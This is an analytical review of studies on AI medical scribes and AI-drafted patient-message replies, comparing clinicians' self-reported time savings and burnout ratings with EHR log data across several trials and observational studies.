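Hawaii Pacific Health, a medical group with four hospitals and 70 clinics, tried a rival scribe, Abridge, from December 2024 to February 2025. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) covers the 79 volunteers from 23 specialties who completed the pilot. All of them filled in a survey before and after the pilot, under their own names. One question was how many hours a week they spent in the EHR outside clinic hours, with answers in one-hour steps from less than one to more than ten.

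| Reported EHR time outside clinic hours | Clinicians before | Clinicians after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours or more a week | 25 | 6 |
| 4 to 7 hours | 18 | 11 |
| 3 hours or less | 36 | 62 |

The researchers took logged times from Epic's Signal dashboard but analysed them only for the 45 "high users", who used the scribe for at least 60% of their notes. Pajama time, Epic's clock-based measure of after-hours work, fell by 3.6 minutes per scheduled day, from 27.5 to 23.9, but the change was not statistically significant (P = .19). Total time in notes, at any hour, fell by 13.6 minutes a day, from 66.2 to 52.6 (P < .001).

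The fall of 3.6 minutes may be slightly overstated. In the kind of test that Harvey and colleagues used, the confidence interval should be centred on the average change. Their interval runs from a fall of 5.8 minutes to a rise of 1.2, so its centre is a fall of 2.3. The P value is also consistent with 2.3 minutes. The discrepancy may have arisen because some clinicians had figures for only one of the two periods.

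To put the survey and the logs in the same unit, the next table multiplies the daily log figures by five, assuming five clinic days a week. For the survey, it uses the middle of each reported range, which is 1.5 hours for the lowest group, 5.5 for the middle group and 9 for the highest.

| Measure | Who | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported EHR time outside clinic hours | All 79 | 4.8 hours a week | 2.6 | −2.2 |
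| Logged pajama time | 45 high users | 2.3 hours a week | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Logged time in notes, at any hour | 45 high users | 5.5 hours a week | 4.4 | −1.1 |

The reported fall of 2.2 hours is about seven times the logged fall in pajama time, but it depends on the midpoints, and the true average of the answers could be a good deal lower. If everybody who changed group moved by a single one-hour step, such as from 8 hours to 7 or from 4 to 3, and nobody else changed, it would take 45 steps to get from the "before" column to the "after" column. That is an average fall of 0.57 hours, or 34 minutes a week, which is nearly twice the logged fall of 18 minutes.

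Harvey and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the scribe decreased time spent in the EHR outside work hours. The survey supports this conclusion, but the logs support it only weakly, because a fall of 3.6 minutes a day (P = .19) could easily be chance.

Clinicians in the pilot also reported being better able to give patients their undivided attention, with their average rating rising from 3.5 to 4.1 out of 5. But among patients of the high users, the share who answered "Yes, definitely" when asked whether the clinician had listened carefully went only from 92.6% to 93.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .36). The patients' scores already had little room to rise, so this result doesn't mean the clinicians were wrong.

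### What counts as after-hours time

Before the pilot began, the clinicians already reported working more hours than the logs showed. Their answers imply an average of at least 3.4 hours a week, counting 8 hours for everyone in the top group, 4 for the middle group and none for the lowest. The logged average was about 2.3.

Part of this gap probably comes from different definitions. The survey let clinicians decide what "outside clinic hours" meant, while pajama time does not start until 5:30 pm on weekdays. A doctor who sees patients only in the mornings and writes notes from one to three every weekday afternoon could truthfully report ten hours a week outside clinic hours and log no pajama time.

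Epic also offers a measure based on the doctor's schedule, called time outside scheduled hours, but it has gaps too. Arndt, Micek and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Vendor-Defined Measures to Accurately Quantify EHR Workload*, describe two imaginary physicians who each have 24 hours of patient appointments a week and do the same work in the EHR. One spreads the appointments over five days and the other fits them into three. Epic leaves out the half-hour before and after each day's appointments, which adds up to five hours a week for the first physician and three for the second. The second physician therefore appears on the dashboard to do two more hours of after-hours work a week. The measure also omits EHR work done in breaks between appointments, such as during a mid-morning meeting.

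Data from real doctors show differences of a similar size. *After-Hours Use of the Electronic Health Record Among Medical and Surgical Specialists* (Pauly, Stafinski and colleagues, 2026) used both Epic measures to follow 71 specialists at a hospital in Edmonton, Canada.

| Specialists in Edmonton | Pajama time, minutes a day | Time outside scheduled hours, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, half-time clinical work or less | 24 | 32 |
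| Medical, more than half-time | 32 | 55 |
| Surgical | 40 | 34 |

For the busier medical specialists, the two measures differ by 22 minutes a day, or 1.8 hours over five days. For surgeons, the order reverses. The measures cover slightly different months because pajama time became available only a year after the system opened, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Pauly and colleagues note that after-hours work has no agreed gold standard measure.

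A difference of 1.8 hours more than covers the gap between 3.4 reported and 2.3 logged hours in Hawaii, so the clinicians' reports before the pilot may have been roughly right under their own definition. Definitions explain the reported change less well. Counting all hours of the day, logged time in notes fell by only 1.1 hours a week, so even if all of that saving had come from after-hours work, it would be half the midpoint estimate of 2.2 hours. Either clinicians also saved time on other EHR tasks or on work that Signal doesn't count, such as reading a long note without touching the mouse, or they overestimated the saving.

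### All users surveyed, high users logged

The survey covered all 79 clinicians, but the logs covered only 45. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison harder to interpret. The difference in coverage could affect both the starting level and the change.

At the start, the remaining 34 clinicians could have had much more after-hours work than the high users. But they would have needed about 5 hours of pajama time a week, more than twice as much as the high users, for the logged average of all 79 to reach even 3.4 hours, the lowest possible reported average. Harvey and colleagues do not give logged times for these 34, so this is possible, though it would be surprising.

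The selection probably has the opposite effect on the change. People who used the scribe for fewer notes had less opportunity to save time with it, so adding their logs would probably reduce the average logged saving and widen the gap between logs and reports. Harvey and colleagues also mention that clinicians may have misjudged their time, or that the scribe may have relieved them of mental work that the log does not measure.

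### Overestimates before there were AI scribes

Clinicians overestimated their after-hours EHR time well before AI scribes existed, even when survey and log used the same definition. Tajirian, Stergiopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Electronic Health Record Use on Physician Burnout*, surveyed 208 physicians and trainees at a Canadian mental health organisation. Both the survey and the logs defined after-hours as 6 pm to 6 am and weekends. The median was 8 hours a month in the survey and 2.37 in the logs. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not match individual answers to logs, and some respondents may have included time spent logging in or answering email.

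In *Electronic health record (EHR) training program identifies a new tool* (DiAngi, Stevens and colleagues, 2019), clinicians at Stanford Children's Health, a Californian network of children's clinics and a hospital, reported two to three times as much after-clinic EHR time as the researchers calculated from logs. But the two measures correlated at 0.99. A correlation that high suggests the data were averages for groups of clinicians, not individual answers. It still indicates that people who report more after-hours work tend to log more of it, even though they exaggerate the amount.

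The Stanford correlation was for the amount of time, while the San Francisco one, which was close to zero, was for a change in it, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Clinicians vary widely in how much they work after hours. In Hawaii, the standard deviation of pajama time before the pilot was 36 minutes, larger than the average. A survey can therefore distinguish clinicians who work two hours a night from those who work none, even if it can't distinguish a saving of five minutes from a saving of one.

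Consistent exaggeration could also explain part of the Hawaiian result. If clinicians report two to three times the logged time, a logged fall of 0.3 hours a week would appear in a survey as a fall of 0.6 to 0.9 hours. That matches the smallest fall consistent with the Hawaiian answers, but it is well short of 2.2 hours.

The Stanford clinicians had answered the survey as part of a training programme that gave them individual lessons in using the EHR more efficiently. Among the 94 who answered the question before and after the training, reported after-clinic EHR time fell 18%, from 5.0 to 4.1 hours a week. The P value was .02, which did not meet the stricter threshold of .01 that DiAngi and colleagues had set. In the logs, the ratio of after-clinic EHR time to scheduled patient time fell 5%, from 0.39 to 0.37, a change that could easily be due to chance (P = .73). The programme involved no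 AI, but the time clinicians reported still fell by a larger percentage than the logged ratio.

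## Scribe trials with a comparison group: Los Angeles, Wisconsin and a five-system study

Randomised trials in Los Angeles and Wisconsin, and a much larger observational study of five American health systems, compared clinicians who had an AI scribe with similar clinicians working without one over the same period. The San Francisco and Hawaii studies had no such comparison group. In Los Angeles, two groups of physicians using rival scribes reported almost the same improvement in their working lives, although only one of the scribes measurably reduced time spent on notes.

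### Los Angeles: similar ratings, different time savings

UCLA Health, a university health system in Los Angeles, wanted to compare two scribes before offering one to all its physicians. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual way of writing notes. The researchers constrained the randomization so that the three groups would start with similar note times, burnout scores and clinic days per week. The trial ran for two months, from November 2024 to early January 2025.

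The main outcome was time in notes per note, taken from the EHR log. The trial's public registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2025), defines it as the change from a physician's average over the previous six months to the second month of the trial. The physicians also completed the Mini-Z 2.0 questionnaire (which covers burnout, stress and the work environment), a four-item task load scale and the work exhaustion items from the Stanford index. The table gives each scribe's effect compared with usual care, with 95% confidence intervals.

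| Measure | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time in notes | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (1.28 to 4.37) | +2.69 (1.14 to 4.23) |
| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |
| Share of visits in which physicians used the scribe | 33.5% | 29.5% |

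UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users' time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4:30 to 3:49. The control group's time fell by 18 seconds, from 4:22 to 4:04, without a scribe. The holidays, knowing they were in a trial, or regression to the mean could each explain the control group's fall. Without that group, Nabla would appear to have saved 41 seconds per note, but the best estimate of its effect is 23 seconds.

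### Did the better ratings come from the time saved?

If the scribes improved physicians' ratings only by saving them time, and in proportion to the time saved, DAX's Mini-Z gain should have been about a fifth of Nabla's, or roughly 0.5 points, because its estimated time saving was about a fifth of Nabla's. DAX's gain was 2.83 points, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 1.28, is more than twice the predicted gain. Physicians were randomly assigned to the three groups, and all three answered the same questionnaires over the same weeks. This trial is therefore stronger evidence than the San Francisco comparison that a scribe can improve ratings in some way other than saving time.

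The time estimates are the weak point. Any true saving between 1.8% and 9.4% fits both confidence intervals, so both scribes might have saved 5%, in which case equal ratings would not be surprising. Overlapping intervals do not show whether the savings differed, which requires a direct comparison of the two products. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), includes one. Time in notes fell 7.8% more with Nabla than with DAX, with a confidence interval from 15.5% to 0.1% (P = .05). The difference is probably real, but it only just clears the usual threshold for statistical significance.

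The comparison of ratings is also imprecise. The published intervals imply a margin of about 1.5 points either way on the difference between the two Mini-Z gains. Both gains were under 3 points, yet Nabla's true gain could have been 1.4 points larger than DAX's or 1.7 points smaller. The results rule out DAX physicians gaining only a fifth as much as Nabla physicians, but not half as much.

The time results are also harder to interpret because physicians chose which visits to record, and recorded only about three in ten. If Nabla's 23-second saving came entirely from the notes it drafted, it saved an average of nearly 80 seconds on each of those. On the same assumption, the favourable end of DAX's interval, 9.4%, would mean a saving of more than a quarter on each drafted note. The trial therefore shows that two months' access to DAX, at the rate physicians chose to use it, made no detectable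 difference to their average time per note, but it doesn't rule out a saving on the notes DAX drafted.

The ratings improved a lot even though physicians still wrote two-thirds of their notes without the scribe. They may have saved it for the visits they found most tiring to document, or they may have been glad to have it whether or not they used it.

Finally, the surveys were secondary outcomes. Lukac and colleagues assessed each of two products with three questionnaires, and making six comparisons raises the likelihood that at least one will look positive by chance. A strict correction divides the usual significance threshold of .05 by six. By approximate calculation from the published intervals, both Mini-Z results easily meet the stricter threshold, DAX's work exhaustion result is borderline, and the other three miss it. Lukac and colleagues describe the survey gains as potential improvements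 that need confirmation in larger trials at several centres.

### Wisconsin: a trial in which everyone gets the tool

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (2025) reports that UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, chose a stepped-wedge design because it could not give a scribe to all the clinicians in its trial at once. In this design, every participant eventually receives the tool, at a randomly assigned time. The 24-week trial had 66 clinicians in three waves and used a scribe made by Abridge, whose product Hawaii Pacific Health tried. A new wave started every six weeks, according to the medical site Consultant360.

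| Wave | Weeks 1–6 | Weeks 7–12 | Weeks 13–18 | Weeks 19–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (22 clinicians) | Usual notes | Scribe | Scribe | Scribe |
| 2 (21 clinicians) | Usual notes | Usual notes | Scribe | Scribe |
| 3 (23 clinicians) | Usual notes | Usual notes | Usual notes | Scribe |

The clinicians who are still waiting show what the calendar does by itself. Suppose that everyone's exhaustion falls by 0.2 points in weeks 7 to 12 because of the summer holidays, and that wave 1's falls by 0.6. Waves 2 and 3 reveal the 0.2, which leaves 0.4 for the scribe. Afshar and Baumann, in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, describe a statistical model that does this for all the periods together:

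score = clinician's own usual level + effect of the period + *b* × (1 with the scribe, 0 without) + noise

The scribe's effect is *b*. Because each clinician serves as their own comparison, the design needs fewer people than a trial like the one in Los Angeles. Its weakness is that the scribe becomes more common over time. In the last six weeks no clinicians are still waiting for the scribe, so the model has to rely on earlier periods to separate the scribe's effect from seasonal changes.

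With 66 people, the waves could also differ by chance. Wave 3 started with the lowest professional fulfilment (3.08 on a five-point scale, against 3.66 and 3.56 in the other waves) and the highest burnout. If its members moved back towards their usual levels while waiting for a scribe, that improvement would have hidden part of any benefit from using one.

The trial had two main outcomes, both from the Stanford index: professional fulfilment, and a burnout score combining work exhaustion with disengagement from other people. Testing two outcomes raises the risk of a false positive, so the researchers split the usual .05 threshold and required P below .025 for each. The burnout score fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62, P < .001). Fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (P = .04), according to the review *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. This would have been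 statistically significant if fulfilment had been the only main outcome, but it missed the .025 threshold. The gain was about a third the size of the fall in burnout.

Wang and Wang report that logged note time also fell, by 0.36 hours (about 22 minutes) per eight hours of scheduled patient time. Clinicians with the scribe used it for a median of 71% of their notes, more than twice the rate in Los Angeles, which may be why the saving was easier to detect.

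The reduction in after-hours work is less certain. Afshar and Baumann found that dividing by scheduled hours had created extreme values. For example, a clinician with one scheduled hour who spends an hour in the EHR that evening appears to do eight hours of after-hours work per eight scheduled. When they removed the top 3% of observations, the estimated saving was 0.19 hours, about 11 minutes, with an interval that reached zero. The saving in note time barely changed after a similar check, at 0.34 hours.

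In interviews after the trial, ten participants described work outside working hours as "rare" since they had adopted the scribe. Nearly all said they would be disappointed, or would consider leaving, if UW Health took it away. Most of the ten used the scribe for nearly every visit, so their after-hours work may have fallen more than average. Still, a hospital that relied on the interviews would expect a much bigger change in after-hours work than the logs show.

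### Smaller and newer trials

Two trials had too few participants to detect modest time savings. Wang and Wang describe a randomised evaluation among paediatric clinicians in which experience and burnout improved, while note time, pajama time and billed work did not change significantly. One participant stopped using the scribe because they found it ineffective. In *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), 25 volunteers in community primary care had DAX for three months and 20 did not. Twelve of the 25 used it for fewer than 45% of their visits, and seven used it for 70% or more.

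Those seven spent 1.4 minutes less on each note for straightforward visits, but the change could easily be chance (P = .38). The researchers also formed the group after seeing who had used DAX most. Access to the scribe was randomly assigned but the amount of use was not, so comparing the seven heaviest users with the control group loses the protection of randomisation.

A newer and larger trial complicates the Los Angeles result, because the scribe that clinicians liked better was also the faster one. In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) gave 160 volunteer clinicians two scribes in random order, a crossover design that compares each clinician's experience of product A with the same clinician's experience of product B. Satisfaction with workflow, on a seven-point scale, rose by 1.91 points with A and 2.51 with B. Clinicians also spent 3.2 fewer minutes a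 day on notes with B than with A (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.9).

Burnout scores, by contrast, improved by about the same amount with both products, and pajama time did not differ meaningfully. Together with the Los Angeles results, this suggests that clinicians may be more satisfied with a scribe that saves them more time, at least when they have tried two, while relief from burnout seems to depend less on time saved. The published averages don't show whether the clinicians who saved more time with B were the ones who preferred it. Finding out would require the kind of matching that Adler-Milstein and colleagues did in San Francisco.

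### Why randomisation does not protect a survey answer

Randomisation makes groups alike at the start, including in ways that nobody measured, but it can't keep participants from knowing which group they are in. Physicians can tell whether they have a scribe because it gives them a draft note after each recorded visit. In a drug trial, a placebo hides the assignment, but nobody has a convincing placebo for a written note.

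Suppose a scribe has no effect on exhaustion, and the true average in both groups is 2.0. The physicians who received the scribe are pleased and hopeful, and rate their exhaustion at 1.9. The others, who volunteered for the trial but did not get a scribe, rate theirs at 2.1. The trial would report a reduction of 0.2, close to the 0.23 for Nabla in Los Angeles. Recruiting ten times as many physicians would narrow the confidence interval around 0.2 but would not bring the estimate closer to the true effect of zero.

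Logged time is less open to bias than clinicians' own reports, but those who know they are in a trial may still hurry their notes or take more care over them.

The Los Angeles trial partly reduced this problem because, according to its registration, UCLA did not tell physicians which of the two scribes they had. Some may have recognised the product, and a later registration, ISRCTN's *Impact of Ambient AI scribe tools on patient experience* (2026), lists the trial as open-label. But even physicians who guessed correctly had received a scribe, so hope and disappointment should have affected the DAX and Nabla groups about equally. The comparison between the two products is therefore fairly well protected from these effects, but the comparison of either one with usual care is not.

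This leaves two explanations for the similar gains in ratings, and the Los Angeles figures fit both. Both scribes may have relieved physicians of remembering and composing, which is tiring but takes few logged minutes. Or both groups may have been equally pleased to have a scribe.

The Wisconsin trial offers a little evidence that the scribe really did relieve clinicians. Pleasure in a new tool should fade, but Afshar and Baumann found no clear sign that the effect on well-being varied over time, and wave 1 had the scribe for 18 weeks. The Stanford questions also don't mention the scribe, so clinicians' liking for it is less likely to have raised their scores. But the clinicians still waiting for the scribe knew they would get it, and impatience may have affected their answers.

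Reviewers disagree on how much weight to give this problem and apply inconsistent standards to it. Gong, Bang and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, rated the Los Angeles trial at low risk of bias in measuring outcomes and the Wisconsin trial as raising "some concerns", because its outcomes were self-reported and unblinded. But physicians in the Los Angeles trial also reported their own burnout and knew whether they had a scribe.

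Gong and colleagues also pooled three studies of work exhaustion and estimated a fall of 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.58). Their prediction interval, an estimate of the range of effects to expect in a new setting, runs from a fall of 1.03 to a rise of 0.33. Besides the two trials, the pool includes an uncontrolled study of AI-drafted replies to patients, although the review presents it as evidence about scribes. Pooling also cannot remove any bias that all three studies share.

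The issue matters more when a trial's main outcome is a self-rating. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* is the registration of a randomised trial of AI summaries of patients' charts. The trial's main outcome is physicians' self-rated task load, compared with a control group, and logged times are among its exploratory outcomes.

### Five health systems: comparing two changes

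Rotenstein and colleagues did not assign scribes at random, but they studied far more clinicians, 8,581 at five academic health systems between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 1,809 received a scribe. At four of the five systems, clinicians chose whether to have one, so those who did were mostly volunteers, who may differ from their colleagues in many ways.

Difference-in-differences, a method for this situation, compares how much each group changes, regardless of how far apart the two groups were at the start. Except for the last row, the table gives unadjusted averages in hours per eight scheduled patient hours.

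| Measure | Adopters, before → after | Non-adopters, before → after | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation time | 2.68 → 2.57 | 2.55 → 2.66 | −0.22 hours (13 minutes) |
| Total EHR time | 7.36 → 6.77 | 7.03 → 6.87 | −0.43 hours (26 minutes) |
| EHR time outside scheduled hours | 3.53 → 3.28 | 3.53 → 3.50 | −0.21 hours (13 minutes) |
| Visits per week | 28.2 → 26.8 | 26.3 → 24.5 | +0.4 visits |

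Adopters' documentation time fell by about seven minutes, while their colleagues' rose by about seven. A before-and-after study of the adopters alone would have found half the benefit. In Los Angeles the control group made the scribe's effect look smaller, but here it made the effect look larger, so a hospital without a control group can't assume it knows whether its estimate is too high or too low.

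These averages are only a rough guide. At each institution, the "after" period starts when the first clinician received a scribe, so it includes months when many of the eventual adopters were still waiting. The researchers' main model uses each clinician's own adoption date. It also allows for lasting differences between clinicians, for changes that affected everyone in a given month and, for the time measures, for the number of visits. It gives these estimates for each eight scheduled hours:

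- 16.0 fewer minutes of documentation (95% confidence interval 13.7 to 18.3)
- 13.4 fewer minutes of total EHR time (9.1 to 17.7)
- 3.1 fewer minutes of EHR time outside scheduled hours (6.8 fewer to 0.5 more), which is not statistically significant

The model also estimates 0.49 additional visits per week (0.17 to 0.81). As the table shows, adopters' visits fell, but by less than their colleagues' did. Rotenstein and colleagues put the extra income at $167 per adopter per month, before the cost of the scribe.

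The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the scribe the adopters would have changed in step with everyone else. The researchers checked whether the two groups were already moving together in the months before adoption, and most of the estimates were compatible with no difference. That check can't rule out a change that happened at the same time as adoption, such as regression to the mean among doctors who asked for a scribe after a bad few months.

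The control group also came mostly from one organisation. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston, supplied 5,007 of the 6,772 non-adopters but only 385 of the adopters, so events there strongly affect the comparison. Rotenstein and colleagues repeated the analysis without each site in turn and found similar savings in documentation and total EHR time. The after-hours result was less stable, and the saving became statistically significant in some of these analyses. The safest conclusion is that adopters saved at most a few minutes of after-hours work, not that they saved none.

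Clinicians who used the scribe more saved more time. The 577 adopters who used it for at least half their visits, about a third of the total, saved 27.3 minutes of documentation per eight scheduled hours, against 9.8 for the rest. Wisconsin's 22 minutes, at a median use of 71%, is similar. But clinicians chose how much to use the scribe, and the heavy users started with more documentation than the other adopters (2.85 hours against 2.61). As in San Francisco, they may have saved more time because they had more to save.

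Heavy users' total EHR time fell by 21.3 minutes, six minutes less than their documentation time did. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians use some of the time they save on notes for other work, such as answering messages or reviewing records, and may value being able to do so. The study did not track where the time went or measure burnout. Rebecca Mishuris, its senior author, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* that savings of this size are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout" in earlier studies. Clinicians who feel much less exhausted after saving two minutes an hour are probably responding to something else as well.

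## AI-drafted replies to patient messages: workload ratings and reply times

Patients' messages to their doctors rose 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Hospitals have responded with AI tools that draft replies. As with AI scribes, clinicians in the first studies reported less strain, but their logs showed no time saved.

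In Epic's version, one language model sorts each incoming message into a category, such as medications or test results. Another drafts a reply from the message and parts of the patient's record. The clinician sees the draft beside the message and clicks either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". The log records when the clinician opened the message, clicked a button and sent the reply, so researchers can separate read time, before the click, from write time, after it.

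### Stanford, 2023: less strain, the same reply time

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians at Stanford. The study compared five weeks in July and August 2023, when the clinicians had access to AI drafts, with five weeks in May and June. It had no control group, and only 73 of the clinicians answered the surveys both before and after the drafts were introduced.

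| Measure | Before | With drafts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task load (0 to 100, lower is better) | 61.3 | 47.3 | about −14 (P < .001) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | 1.95 | 1.62 | −0.33 (P < .001) |
| Agreement that drafts save time (1 = strongest) | 2.23 | 2.29 | none detected (P = .55) |
| Logged time per reply | 260 s | 268 s | +11.8 s (P = .19) |

The change in the last row covers only the 138 clinicians who sent replies in both periods, so it differs slightly from the gap between the two averages.

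On average, clinicians started from the draft in 20% of the replies for which they had one. A quarter of replies had no draft, so an average clinician used one for about 15% of all replies. A saving of 40 seconds on each of those would have lowered the overall average by 6 seconds. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 6 seconds faster per reply to 29 seconds slower, so the logs don't rule out a saving on the replies that started from a draft.

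Clinicians used so few drafts that the fall in task load is hard to explain. The average clinician used 8.6 in five weeks, or about one every three working days. The 58 gastroenterology physicians and advanced practitioners averaged 1.1 drafts each, yet the 21 who answered both surveys reported a 16-point fall in task load. Even if those 21 had used all of the group's drafts, they would have averaged about three each.

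Most of their improvement probably had other causes. Garcia and colleagues mention the novelty of the tool and the Hawthorne effect, in which people change because they know they are being studied. The second survey was also in August, when some clinicians may have just had a holiday. In the Los Angeles trial, physicians used the scribes for three visits in ten, and the scribes lowered task load by the equivalent of only 8 to 10 points on the same scale compared with a control group. Reading a draft before writing their own reply may have helped clinicians, and the log would not record that as use, but it seems unlikely to account for 16 points.

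### A rating that matched the expectation

Clinicians' average agreement that the drafts save time was almost the same before they had used the tool (2.23) as after the five-week pilot (2.29), so the later average is not evidence of what the drafts did. If Stanford had surveyed them only after the pilot, 2.29 would have looked like a favourable judgement based on experience.

The simplest explanation is that nothing in the clinicians' work contradicted what they already believed. As with the San Francisco scribe, the change was probably too small to notice, at a few seconds in a reply that took more than four minutes on average. Quality is easier to judge because clinicians can read the draft. Primary care clinicians had modest expectations of quality and rated it better after the pilot (2.73 before, 2.23 after, lower is better, P = .04). DR. INFO's score of 4.27 for time saving has no "before"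 figure, so it is unclear how much of it was expectation.

Some of the Stanford clinicians changed their minds. Their time ratings became more spread out (the standard deviation grew from 0.82 to 1.20), although the average stayed the same. The table shows how the ratings and the logs changed for each group.

| Group (number surveyed) | "Saves time" rating, before → after | Net Promoter Score | Change in logged time per reply |
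|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care pharmacists (7) | 1.71 → 1.43 | +71 | +54 s |
| Primary care nurses (5) | 2.20 → 3.20 | −60 | −28 s |
| Primary care physicians and advanced practitioners (30) | 2.23 → 2.20 | +13 | +9 s |
| Gastroenterology nurses (10) | 2.20 → 1.90 | +50 | −9 s |
| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practitioners (21) | 2.43 → 2.67 | −19 | +20 s |

The pharmacists became the most convinced that the drafts saved time, but their logged time rose the most. The primary care nurses lost faith in the tool, although their replies got faster. These groups are tiny, and their changes in logged time could easily be due to chance. The log figures also include clinicians who skipped the survey. Still, a hospital that used these ratings to decide who should keep the tool would have given it to the pharmacists and taken it from the nurses, the opposite of what the logs suggest.

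### San Diego: more reading and longer replies

The second early study, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), had two control groups. It randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians at UC San Diego Health to receive drafts immediately or three weeks later, and those still waiting served as one control group, as in the Wisconsin scribe trial. The other consisted of 70 physicians in the same departments who had not volunteered.

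Read time rose by 21.8% (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%). Write time fell by 5.9%, which could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from a 16.6% fall to a 6.2% rise). The replies were 17.9% longer. Before the drafts arrived, the first group's median times were 26 seconds for reading and 70 for writing, so these changes amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing.

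The physicians' comments were mixed. One who rated the drafts 7 or 8 out of 10 wrote that they reduced the time spent on messages, and another with a similar score called them "net even". A physician who gave a low score complained that the drafts created extra work because they always recommended an appointment.

Tai-Seale and colleagues also published some of the drafts. In one case, a patient wrote about elbow pain, and the draft suggested considering an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy. The physician kept only the first sentence, a greeting, and wrote the medical advice, explaining that an x-ray was unlikely to show much and asking the patient to come in for an examination.

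### Reading, deciding, writing and checking

A Dutch study shows more clearly how time spent reading can cancel out time saved in writing. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, analysed 919 replies by 100 physicians at a university hospital in 2024. The table gives medians, so the read and write times don't add up to the totals.

| Type of reply | Replies | Read time | Write time | Total time | Words sent |
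|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank reply | 390 | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 |
| Draft, with at least 10% of its text kept | 227 | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 |
| Draft, with almost all of its text discarded | 302 | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 |

Physicians who built on the draft spent 14 fewer seconds writing but 19 more seconds reading, and the difference in total time was not significant (P = .69). Their messages were also about 60% longer, which may benefit patients. But physicians discarded most of the text in more than half of the drafts they opened, and those replies took the longest.

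The physicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in the three rows may have differed in difficulty. The draft was on the screen even when physicians started from a blank reply, and some probably read it before rejecting it, so the blank replies are an imperfect baseline. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues did not survey the physicians, so the study has no data on whether they felt faster.

Answering a message means reading it, deciding what to advise, writing the reply and checking it. The log splits these steps only at the click that starts the reply, so read time usually includes deciding, and write time includes checking. The next table gives invented times, in seconds, for one message about a side effect. In the last column, a nurse edits the draft, then the doctor decides on the advice and approves the text.

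| Step | Doctor, blank reply | Doctor, with draft | Nurse and doctor, with draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 30 | 50 | nurse 70, doctor 25 |
| Deciding | 40 | 40 | doctor 40 |
| Writing | 80 | 40 | nurse 60 |
| Checking | 10 | 30 | doctor 25 |
| Total | 160 | 160 | nurse 130, doctor 90 |

When the doctor works alone, the draft cuts writing time from 80 seconds to 40, but reading and checking each take 20 seconds longer, so the total stays at 160 seconds. The doctor could still honestly report that the draft made replying easier, since writing can be more tiring than reading.

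When the nurse edits the draft, the doctor's time falls from 160 seconds to 90, but the nurse spends 130 seconds, so the clinic's total rises to 220. A hospital that surveyed only doctors, or analysed only their logs, would find a 44% saving. The arrangement may still be sensible, because doctors' time is scarcer and costs more, but the hospital should count the nurse's time before deciding.

*An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) describes a pilot with 323 clinicians and support staff in 13 specialties. Using a draft saved an average of 13 seconds per message, with support staff saving 23 seconds and clinicians only 3. Clinicians still used the drafts more often, for 43% of messages compared with 33% for scheduling staff.

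Support staff may have had more time to save than clinicians. In one radiation oncology department, nurses averaged 6.4 minutes to write a reply and clinicians 3.6 (*Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology*, 2026). Xi (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study in which messages about clinical interpretation took physicians the most time each, while scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

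Checking is the hardest step to shorten because the clinician remains responsible for every word. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI drafts of 24 reports on how well patients were following their treatment. They changed only about 8% of the content but did not report a significant time saving, since they still had to verify all of it. Their ratings were no more optimistic than this workflow would suggest.

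### Faster replies, slower inboxes

Some newer studies do find quicker replies, but mostly by comparing replies that used a draft with replies that did not. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 health professionals in New York between October 2023 and August 2024. These professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, and replies that used a draft took 6.76% less time. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives the medians as 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without.

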